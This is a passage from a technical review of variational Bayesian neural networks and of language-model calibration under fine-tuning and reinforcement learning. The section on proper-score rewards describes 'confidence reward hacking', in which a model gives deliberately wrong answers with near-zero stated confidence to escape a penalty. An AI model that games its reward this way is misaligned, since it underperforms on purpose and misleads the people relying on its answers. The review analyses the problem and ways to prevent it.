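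| Standard deviation of each weight | Data term (nats) | KL term | Total | Total with the KL term multiplied by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 966 | 1,066 | 197 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 222 | 622 | 422 |
| 1 (the prior) | 693 | 0 | 693 | 693 |

The network in the second row has a total 444 nats lower than the first, although its data loss is four times as high. Even the network that has learned nothing has a lower total than the first. Giving the KL term a weight of 0.1 reverses the ranking, so the network that fits the data best has the lowest total. That network may not predict new data best, because the data term covers only the training examples.

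### Weights that return to the prior

*Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2025) describes a 50-layer image classifier with over a million weights, trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. During training, the KL term shrank towards zero while the data term did not visibly improve, and the network's test accuracy was 28.6%. A second network, trained with more emphasis on the data term, reached 87.3% but had a worse value of the standard variational objective.

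Their remedy multiplies the data term by the number of weights divided by the number of examples, here more than 1,000. This is equivalent to training on that many copies of the dataset. In their experiments on adapting pretrained image and text classifiers, it took less than three hours to reach accuracy comparable to that of a grid search that took over 88 hours. In a regression example, the reweighted fit was close to the exact posterior near the data but too confident far from it.

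In a wide enough network, the fit can return completely to the prior. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) calculates the best mean-field fit for networks with one hidden layer and no activation function. With 100 examples, a noise variance of 1, and ten uncorrelated, standardised inputs that explain half the variance of the output, its formula gives a threshold of 1,000 hidden units. In any wider network, the variational objective is lowest when every weight's mean is zero. The average prediction is then zero for every input, although ordinary least squares would find the relationship easily.

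A smaller weight on the KL term can prevent this. With 10,000 hidden units in the same example, the weight must be below about 0.32 before the average prediction can move away from zero. In general, no single scaling of the weight matches both the average prediction and the variance of the exact posterior. Matching the average prediction requires a weight proportional to one over the square root of the width, while matching the variance requires a weight proportional to one over the width. At the second rate, the average prediction is the least-squares one, as if there were no prior. The proof covers only linear networks, so its exact rates may not hold for a practical classifier.

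The weight should therefore be chosen on held-out data. Totals computed with different weights can't be compared, so the choice should be based on the held-out cross-entropy of the averaged predictions.

### Why totals don't rank different models

Even a perfect approximation wouldn't make the total a measure of performance on new data. If q equals the posterior, the total is −ln p(D), which splits into one term per training example:

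−ln p(D) = Σᵢ −ln p(yᵢ | all earlier examples)

This is the total log loss of a Bayesian forecaster who predicts each label before seeing it. The later terms resemble a test on new data, but the early ones mostly reflect the prior. Suppose the data determine a weight precisely, at a value well inside its prior. Making the prior ten times wider divides the prior density at that value by about ten, which adds 2.3 nats to the total but has almost no effect on the predictions. A million such weights would add 2.3 million nats.

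Lotfi and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 100 noisy points from a curve made of nine frequencies. A model with only three frequencies had a log marginal likelihood of 53.8, compared with 28.9 for a nine-frequency model that fitted the curve much better. After about 50 points the nine-frequency model was better at predicting the next one, but its poor early predictions kept its marginal likelihood lower until there were 297 points. Counting only the terms after the first 85 points put the nine-frequency model ahead, 28.9 to 11.45.

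They also compared 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Networks with higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate under a narrow prior but less accurate under a wide one, although changing the prior barely affected accuracy. The marginal likelihoods were estimated with the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one solution and heavily penalises networks with many weights, so the approximation may partly explain these results. Dropping the early terms of the marginal likelihood gave a positive correlation with accuracy under either prior. The main outliers were large, overconfident networks, and temperature scaling brought them closer to the trend.

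With an approximate posterior, the total also includes KL(q‖posterior), which differs from one model to another. Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026) prove in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO* that, for Bayesian linear regression, choosing the prior and noise levels by the ELBO leads to underfitting if q treats the weights as independent, and to overfitting if q has a low-rank covariance. Both restrictions on q are used to save computing time, but they can lead to opposite errors with the same data and model.

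Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how loose the variational bound can be. Expressed in bits, the objective is the length of a message that transmits the training labels to someone who already has the images, including the cost of describing the weights. They compared it with a prequential code, which trains an ordinary network on the labels sent so far and uses it to encode the next block. For the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 the results were:

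| Code | Length (thousand bits) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every class | 166 | 10% |
| Best variational code | 89.0 | 62–67% |
| Best prequential code | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The variational network's accuracy is given as a range because the paper reports two figures for it. Blier and Ollivier selected each network by message length, which for the variational code led them to small, inaccurate networks. Networks that generalise well also compress the labels well, but the variational objective greatly overstates the message length they need.

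The objective did give a useful result when the labels of handwritten digits were replaced with random ones. An ordinary network can memorise such labels, but the variational total settled at the code length for assigning every class equal probability, with a KL term near zero, because there was nothing to learn.

### Cold posteriors

Another assumption is that the exact posterior predicts well. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested this by sampling networks from the posterior instead of fitting a variational approximation. They also sampled from "cold" posteriors, which are sharpened by raising the posterior density to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. This temperature acts on the distribution of the weights, unlike the one in temperature scaling, which divides the logits.

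They sampled 27 networks with 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and seven smaller networks for classifying film reviews. At T = 1, which corresponds to the exact posterior, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and cross-entropy both improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1 and remained better even at 0.0001. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature also improved the Brier score and ECE.

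Wenzel and colleagues tested whether sampling errors explained the result. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior, the sampler agreed with a slower, more exact method, and both did best at T = 1. They also estimated that infinitely many samples would not fix the exact posterior's poor performance on CIFAR-10. They found that earlier papers on variational networks had often given the KL term a weight between 0.00001 and 0.5. This adjustment is related, but it sharpens only the likelihood, not the prior.

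One proposed cause of the cold posterior effect is data augmentation, which trains on flipped and cropped copies of each image. The copies carry some extra information, but the usual posterior counts each image once, so a lower temperature could compensate. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) concludes that the effect is largely an artefact of augmentation and that cooling isn't needed for near-optimal performance. Augmentation can't be the only cause, because Wenzel and colleagues saw the effect on film reviews without it. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that the effect depends on the architecture and can survive without augmentation.

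Another explanation, which Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue for in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, is that common priors overestimate the label noise in carefully curated datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. If another annotator would almost certainly give the same answer, a label should count for more than it does in the standard likelihood. At T = 0.1, each label counts as ten independent labels that all agree. By this argument, cooling would be less appropriate for a dataset with many wrong labels.

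The prior may also contribute to the problem. When Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from their standard normal prior, a typical network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every image, which is an implausible belief to hold about a classifier before training. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, so a better prior would need a different form.

For variational networks there is a further cause, which can operate even when the prior and likelihood are correct. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show it in linear regression. Take two weights with standard normal priors and 50 training inputs, all equal to (1, 1), with a noise variance of 1. The data determine the sum of the weights but say nothing about their difference. Independent Gaussians can't represent this,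 so the mean-field fit compromises:

| Input | Exact variance of the prediction | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), like the training data | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| (1, −1), unlike the training data | 2.000 | 0.039 |

The fit is underconfident where the data lie and badly overconfident elsewhere. In this model, a cold posterior keeps the same means and multiplies the variances by T, so a temperature of about 0.5 would correct the underconfidence in the first row but worsen the overconfidence in the second. Odgers and colleagues prove that, averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field variance is never smaller than the exact one. Their argument may explain why cooling helps variational networks on familiar data, but it can't explain the results of Wenzel and colleagues, who didn't use a mean-field approximation.

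### Better predictions from a worse posterior

Since sharpening the posterior can improve predictions, a good test loss is poor evidence that q is close to the posterior. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a straight-line model that assumes too little noise. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. The approximation with the best test log-likelihood, of those tried, had a 95% interval from −0.29 to 1.99. Its extra spread improved the predictions by making up for the missing noise, but its interval includes zero, so it no longer supports the conclusion that the slope is positive.

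In this case the posterior needed to be wider, whereas the image classifiers did better with a sharper one. Whether widening or sharpening helps depends on what is wrong with the model. Deshpande and colleagues also found the mismatch in a correctly specified model with only ten data points, where a moderately widened approximation predicted better than the exact posterior.

A better test log-likelihood doesn't guarantee smaller prediction errors either. In another example, two models were fitted to 100,000 points. The first had the correct form for the average but the wrong noise distribution, and the second had the correct noise distribution but the wrong form for the average. On 395,000 test points, the second model had the better average log-likelihood (−1.389 against −1.420) but the larger root mean squared error (1.025 against 1.000). Both differences are small but exceed the sampling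 error.

### Variational training of large networks

These problems led many researchers to believe that variational training couldn't give large networks both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates. Shen, Daheim and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against this in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024). Their optimiser, IVON, uses nearly as little compute per training step as Adam. It estimates the curvature of the loss for each weight and gives weights with higher curvature a smaller standard deviation. They normally leave the KL term at full weight, but set the strength of the prior as they would ordinary weight decay.

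The table compares IVON with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The ImageNet network has 50 layers and the CIFAR-100 network has 18. "IVON, mean weights" uses a single network with every weight set to its mean, and "IVON, averaged" averages the predictions of 64 sampled networks.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (nats) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
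| ImageNet | AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| ImageNet | SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| ImageNet | IVON, mean weights | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| ImageNet | IVON, averaged | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-100 | AdamW | 64.1% | 3.357 | 0.278 |
| CIFAR-100 | SGD | 74.5% | 1.083 | 0.113 |
| CIFAR-100 | IVON, mean weights | 74.5% | 1.284 | 0.152 |
| CIFAR-100 | IVON, averaged | 75.1% | 0.912 | 0.021 |

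On CIFAR-100, IVON's mean weights alone were worse calibrated than SGD, so the whole improvement in ECE came from averaging predictions. On ImageNet, averaging accounted for most of the improvement. For a 110-layer network on TinyImageNet, however, the mean weights alone had an ECE of 0.053, compared with 0.176 for SGD. Averaging the predictions of 64 networks takes about 64 times as much computation per prediction, which is not included in the training times.

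The comparison also doesn't include a temperature-scaled SGD network. A single temperature often removes most of an ordinary network's calibration error, so someone who needs calibrated probabilities only on data like the training data might get them more easily that way. Temperature scaling couldn't provide IVON's accuracy gains over SGD, though these were modest.

Shen and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models from scratch. For the largest, with 773 million weights, IVON lowered validation perplexity from 13.0 to 12.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so this is a drop of about 0.03 nats per token. This small gain shows that the KL term needn't stop a large network from learning. The result is consistent with the theorems about wide networks, because they describe the lowest possible total as the width goes to infinity, not what an optimiser reaches in a finite network.

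A lower loss still didn't always come with better calibration. On CIFAR-10, combining five separately trained IVON networks raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.4% and cut the cross-entropy from 0.219 to 0.179 nats, but ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.029. The combined model separated the classes better, and a temperature fitted after averaging might have removed some of the extra calibration error.

The learned variances can also help monitor training. Shen and colleagues used them to estimate how the loss on each training image would change if that image were left out of training. On ImageNet, this estimate closely followed the test loss without using any test data. An estimate calculated the same way from AdamW's statistics drifted towards zero, like the training loss.

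*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) applies IVON to the small sets of added weights that people often train when adapting a large language model, and reports better accuracy and calibration than AdamW and two other Bayesian methods. It also studies the effect of changes made after training to the effective sample size, the number that multiplies the average data loss. A larger value narrows the weight distribution, much as a lower posterior temperature does.

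*Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trains a vision transformer with about 305 million weights on a different objective. It centres the prior on pretrained weights, so even a network that stays close to the prior has useful features. It reports lower error and better uncertainty estimates than three other approximate Bayesian methods.

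Variational networks remain weak away from their training data. In a simple curve-fitting test in *VIKING* (2025), which proposes a rival method, IVON fitted the data well, but its sampled curves barely indicated where the model was uncertain. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cites large evaluations in which variational networks were often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and argues that they need explicit calibration. Lowering the temperature or the KL weight to improve results on familiar data could make this overconfidence worse, as it does for the input (1, −1) in the regression example. The held-out data used to choose either setting should therefore include the kinds of input the network will receive in use.

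## Calibration of language models before and after fine-tuning

A language model's probabilities are usually well calibrated after pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning the model into an assistant often improves its answers but makes it overconfident. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers does not penalize overconfidence, but researchers can add a proper score to the reward to do so. In an experiment from 2026, this cut the calibration error of the model's stated confidence by more than half, though the model got slightly fewer answers right.

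### Token probabilities, answer probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, so it is a classifier with a very large number of classes. To measure its calibration, we run it over held-out text. At each position, we record the probability of its top token and whether that token came next. We then compute the ECE as we would for an image classifier.

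Users usually care about whole answers. In a multiple-choice question the answer is a single token, so the probabilities of A, B, C and D are the probabilities of the answers. A longer answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "The capital of France is Paris" 15% of the time. The answer Paris then has a probability of 95%, although no single wording has more than 50%. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives only the probability of that wording, and the product shrinks as the response gets longer. For 200 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, it is 0.13.

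To get around this, Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 responses to each question and group them by meaning, using another language model where necessary. The confidence is the largest group's share of the responses. If the model is calibrated, the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where it makes up 70% of the samples. The confidence for a single question is approximate, since a share of 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Another method, P(True), needs less computation. The model is given a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct, and the probability of the token "true" is the confidence.

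Stated confidence is the percentage or phrase a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) converts seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", into evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. We can then compare these numbers with how often the answers are right. A model's stated confidence need not match its token probabilities, because the stated confidence is itself generated text.

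### Why one pass over the text helps

Image classifiers often train on the same 50,000 images hundreds of times, but language models train on most of their pretraining text about once. Each batch is therefore new to the model, and the loss on it just before the update estimates the loss on unseen text. Memorising earlier batches does little to lower this loss, and confident mistakes raise it, so the logits can't keep growing as they do once an image classifier has fitted all its training labels.

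If a model gives its top token a probability of 0.9 in contexts where that token is right 80% of the time, training keeps lowering the probability because new batches keep including such contexts. The theory that minimising loss produces calibration assumes that training will make easy improvements like this one.

Calibration can still worsen during training. Durai (2025, *Phases of Uncertainty*) trained five small GPT-2 models for 3,000 updates on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and divided training into three phases according to changes in confidence. Between the first and second phases, confidence rose and the average ECE rose from 0.0049 to 0.0058. On news articles, which the models had not trained on, it rose from 0.033 to 0.040. The same pattern appeared in all five runs, and Durai concludes that the final checkpoint is not always the most reliable.

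That is reasonable advice, but an increase of 0.0009 would hardly matter to a user. Durai reports that calibration stabilised in the third phase, but that phase covers only the last 50 updates. The type of text mattered far more than the phase, since the ECE was about seven times as high on news articles as on Wikipedia.

### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether calibration extends from tokens to meanings in more than 650 experiments. They used models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Pretrained models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated in nearly every case, even when they had under a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

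Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before answering, worsened this calibration on mathematics. Pretrained models became underconfident on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples. If the right answer appears in 60% of the samples for every question and the wrong answers are scattered, the most common answer is always right, but its confidence is only 0.6. However, a user who takes one response at random has a 0.6 chance of getting the right answer.

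This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, which requires a model to predict its own answers before it starts writing. They tested the theory by training small add-on modules for Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. The underlying model was usually well calibrated where these predictions were accurate. The answers were harder to predict when the model normally needed several steps of reasoning to reach them.

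### What instruction tuning changes

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which lowers the cross-entropy on example answers. They may then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to produce answers that score highly under a reward model that predicts people's preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

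In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared the model's calibration before and after fine-tuning on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and fine-tuning made its calibration significantly worse. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams, which suggests that fine-tuning changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge.

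Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same effect in six newer models. The table compares each pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version on MMLU, using the probabilities of the answer letters.

| Model | Accuracy before | After | ECE before | After | Brier score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
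| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Every model became more accurate, but its Brier score got worse. The smaller Gemma model's ECE is almost equal to its error rate of 42%, as happens when a model is nearly certain of every answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, but with that error rate a Brier score averaged over four options could not reach 0.42, so the reported Brier scores probably refer only to the chosen answer.

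The "after" figures use the chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Without it, the tuned models' average ECE falls only from 0.22 to 0.19, compared with 0.06 for the pretrained models, so the training causes most of the increase.

Calibration also depends on the type of fine-tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pretrained version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one also trained with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning still uses cross-entropy, which is a proper loss, while DPO does not.

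Reinforcement learning from human feedback can raise a model's confidence without adding knowledge. It usually maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. At the optimum, each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives two answers calibrated probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model scores the first answer one point higher. With β = 0.5, the first answer's probability rises to 0.92. If it scored higher only because it is better written, its chance of being right is still 60%.

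It may be possible to correct some of this overconfidence without labelled answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a pretrained model's confidence to adjust that of a fine-tuned one. Using a pretrained Gemma model's confidence reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. On medical exam questions, the ECE of a Llama model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO fell from 25.2% to 5.4%.

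### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. They showed each model the same answer either as its own earlier response or as part of the user's message, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases. They suggest presenting the answer as the user's when asking a model for its confidence. This lowered the average ECE by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 for the three methods, respectively.

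The difference in confidence is convincing because only the apparent source of the answer changed. The improvement in calibration is harder to interpret because the test includes all four options for each question, so three quarters of the proposed answers are wrong. Almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will therefore improve the ECE. In normal use, people ask about the answer the model chose, which for these models was right 58% to 83% of the time, so the same reduction could make some of them underconfident.

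### Better answers from a worse loss

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes fine-tuning GPT-3 for 16 epochs on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The model began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch, but more epochs improved both its reward-model score and people's preference ratings, so the researchers chose the final model by its reward-model score.

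This can happen because the loss depends on the exact answer a person wrote, while a request may have many good answers. Suppose there are 100 equally good answers and the person is equally likely to write any of them. One model puts half its probability on bad answers and spreads the rest evenly over the good ones. Its average loss is 5.3 nats, and half its answers are good. Another model puts 90% on a single good answer and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 99. Its average loss is 6.8 nats, but all its answers are good.

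A lower training loss doesn't guarantee a lower test loss either. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) fine-tuned a model on the instructions as well as the answers. On the LIMA dataset, this gave a higher average training loss than the usual method (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower test loss.

Whether longer training helps can also depend on how many answers the user samples. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with cross-entropy on 12,000 competition mathematics problems. They tested it on 500 others and measured how often at least one of N sampled answers was right:

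| Epoch | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples | About 4,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

If a model has a chance p of solving a problem with one sample, it has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^N of solving it at least once with N samples. If p were 7.4% for every problem, 256 samples would almost certainly solve them all. The model actually solved 44.5%, so by the fourth epoch it must have had almost no chance on more than half the problems. Chen and colleagues found that it had become much more confident in its preferred answers, though few of the most confident ones were right, so sampling again tends to produce the same wrong answer.

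Their remedy is to use the negative log of the probability that at least one of N samples is correct as the training loss. With N = 256, a correct answer that already has a probability of 0.1 contributes almost nothing to this loss, so training does little to increase its probability further. This limited the growth in confidence and improved results with many samples. A developer whose users will see only one answer would still prefer the fourth epoch of ordinary training.

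### Why a right-or-wrong reward gives no reason to express doubt

A program can often check answers to mathematics and programming problems. Reinforcement learning then gives the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model's best estimate is that the answer to a problem is 12 with probability 60% and 15 with probability 40%. Always answering 12 earns 0.6 on average, and sometimes answering 15 earns less. The best policy therefore always answers 12, so the model's sampled confidence is 100% when its chance of being right is 60%. Training on the total variation distance to the label causes overconfidence in the same way.

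The reward is the same whether the model writes "60% sure" or "99% sure", so training doesn't correct its stated confidence. Admitting ignorance gets a reward of 0, while a guess with a 1% chance of being right gets 0.01 on average.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tested several models on the American Mathematics Competitions of 2023 and 2024 and found an ECE above 0.3 for all of them. This finding depends partly on how we measure confidence. For Qwen3-8B, the ECEs on the two competitions were 0.370 and 0.492 with stated confidence, but 0.204 and 0.329 with token probabilities.

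Ma and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with a right-or-wrong reward. Its average confidence on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They argue that this kind of training necessarily leads to overconfidence, because the best policy puts all its probability on a single response. However, any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, so a policy can spread its probability over several responses and still be optimal. But when one final answer is more likely to be correct than the others, an optimal policy must put all its probability on that answer.

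### Adding a proper score to the reward

Damani and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model states a confidence c with its answer and receives

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

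It is highest when the stated confidence equals p, and the maximum, p², grows with p. The model therefore gains both from being calibrated and from being right more often.

Both terms are necessary because, with only the Brier score, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state zero confidence and incur no penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. The table shows the expected reward for a genuine attempt with calibrated confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero earns about 0 under every reward.

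| Reward | 60% chance of being right | 20% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Minus the Brier score | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| Right or wrong minus the Brier score | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Right or wrong minus twice the Brier score | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Right or wrong minus the log loss | −0.07 | −0.30 |

A negative figure means that the deliberate mistake earns more reward. Tan and colleagues prove that the Brier score is safe with a weight of up to 1. The ordinary log loss is unsafe with any positive weight, because at a low enough chance of success its penalty exceeds the expected reward for being right. In their experiments on text-based questions and mathematics, unsafe rewards sometimes led to hacking, while safe ones were resistant to it.

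Safe rewards can still differ in which errors they penalize more. The Brier version penalizes a stated confidence equally for being 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. Another reward from Tan and colleagues gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is 0.6, stating 0.8 lowers the expected reward by 0.077, while stating 0.4 lowers it by 0.038. Both expected rewards are highest when the model states the true chance, but real models don't reach that maximum exactly, and Tan and colleagues found that they tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. A reward like the second one might suit a user for whom overconfidence is more harmful than underconfidence.

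### Separating reasoning from confidence

A combined reward may still interfere with learning to solve problems. Ma and colleagues argue that when a model is overconfident, the gradient that raises accuracy also tends to raise confidence, while calibration requires lower confidence. Their calculation holds the target accuracy fixed, although higher accuracy would itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

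Their method, DCPO, has the model write its reasoning and answer first, then its confidence. The reasoning and answer tokens are rewarded only for whether the answer is right. The confidence tokens are penalized by the distance between the stated confidence and a target. This target is a weighted average of the success rate over several attempts at the problem and the result of the current attempt, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If six of eight attempts succeed and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one.

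The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B, which was already an instruction-tuned model before this training, over five sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Training | Measure of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 |
| No further training | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
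| Right-or-wrong reward | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Right-or-wrong reward minus the Brier score | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning, and its stated confidence had about a third of the ECE. The Brier reward was nearly as well calibrated as DCPO but 4.3 percentage points less accurate. In the programming tests, DCPO was again more accurate and slightly better calibrated than the Brier reward. Some individual results are noisy. On the 2024 AIME, for example, the Brier reward's accuracy was 32.8%, against 40.0% for the right-or-wrong reward with stated confidence, a difference of about two of the exam's 30 problems.

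The right-or-wrong reward did not increase the ECE, because accuracy rose at least as much as confidence. Ma and colleagues base their claim that calibration deteriorated on a measure that counts only overconfident bins. That measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. The reward more clearly harmed how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence. At 0.5, confidence gives no information about which answers are right.

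Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's penalty isn't proper, because it uses the absolute distance, which favours certainty when the target is a single outcome. Including the success rate over several attempts reduces this problem.

### When stated confidence hardly varies

A proper reward can correct only the confidence values that a model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. They prove that the learning signal for each confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model produces it. If a model states 0.3 in one response out of a thousand, it will learn very slowly to use that value, even where 0.3 would be correct.

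Training Qwen3-8B with the Brier reward lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC. The model shifted probability among a few confidence values that it used often, which corrected its average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To fix this, they add supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question, give each response a target confidence much like DCPO's, and train on equal numbers of examples for every target value. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong answers without learning to imitate the reasoning that led to them. Across 16 tests and five reinforcement learning methods, the added fine-tuning improved calibration and how well confidence separated right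 from wrong answers, while accuracy stayed similar.

### Guessing and declining to answer

Some users would prefer no answer to a doubtful one. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, consider a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value r between them for a fallback such as "I don't know". Attempting an answer then has a higher expected reward than the fallback only if its chance of being right is above r. But training directly on this reward can produce a model that always gives the fallback. If few attempts succeed early in training, the fallback has the higher average reward, so the model learns to prefer it. Once the model almost never attempts an answer, it gets almost no training signal from successful attempts that could reverse this.

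They therefore maximise

(1 − r) ln P(success) + r ln P(no error)

The first term becomes very negative as the chance of success approaches zero, which discourages the model from giving up entirely. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. If the original model attempted every problem, it got about 21% right, and the cautious version attempted about 27% and got two thirds of those right. Compared with the Brier reward plus a confidence threshold for answering, Arora and colleagues' method had more successes at lower error rates.

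Models still differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and allows them to decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, followed by two models at 12% and 13%.

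These rates measure abstention, not calibration or knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, could get its result by declining almost everything it didn't know. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 43, which implies that it got about 24% of the questions wrong and declined 9%, for a hallucination rate of about 73%. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the new version, after Claude Fable 5.2, but this ranking doesn't show how often either model guesses.

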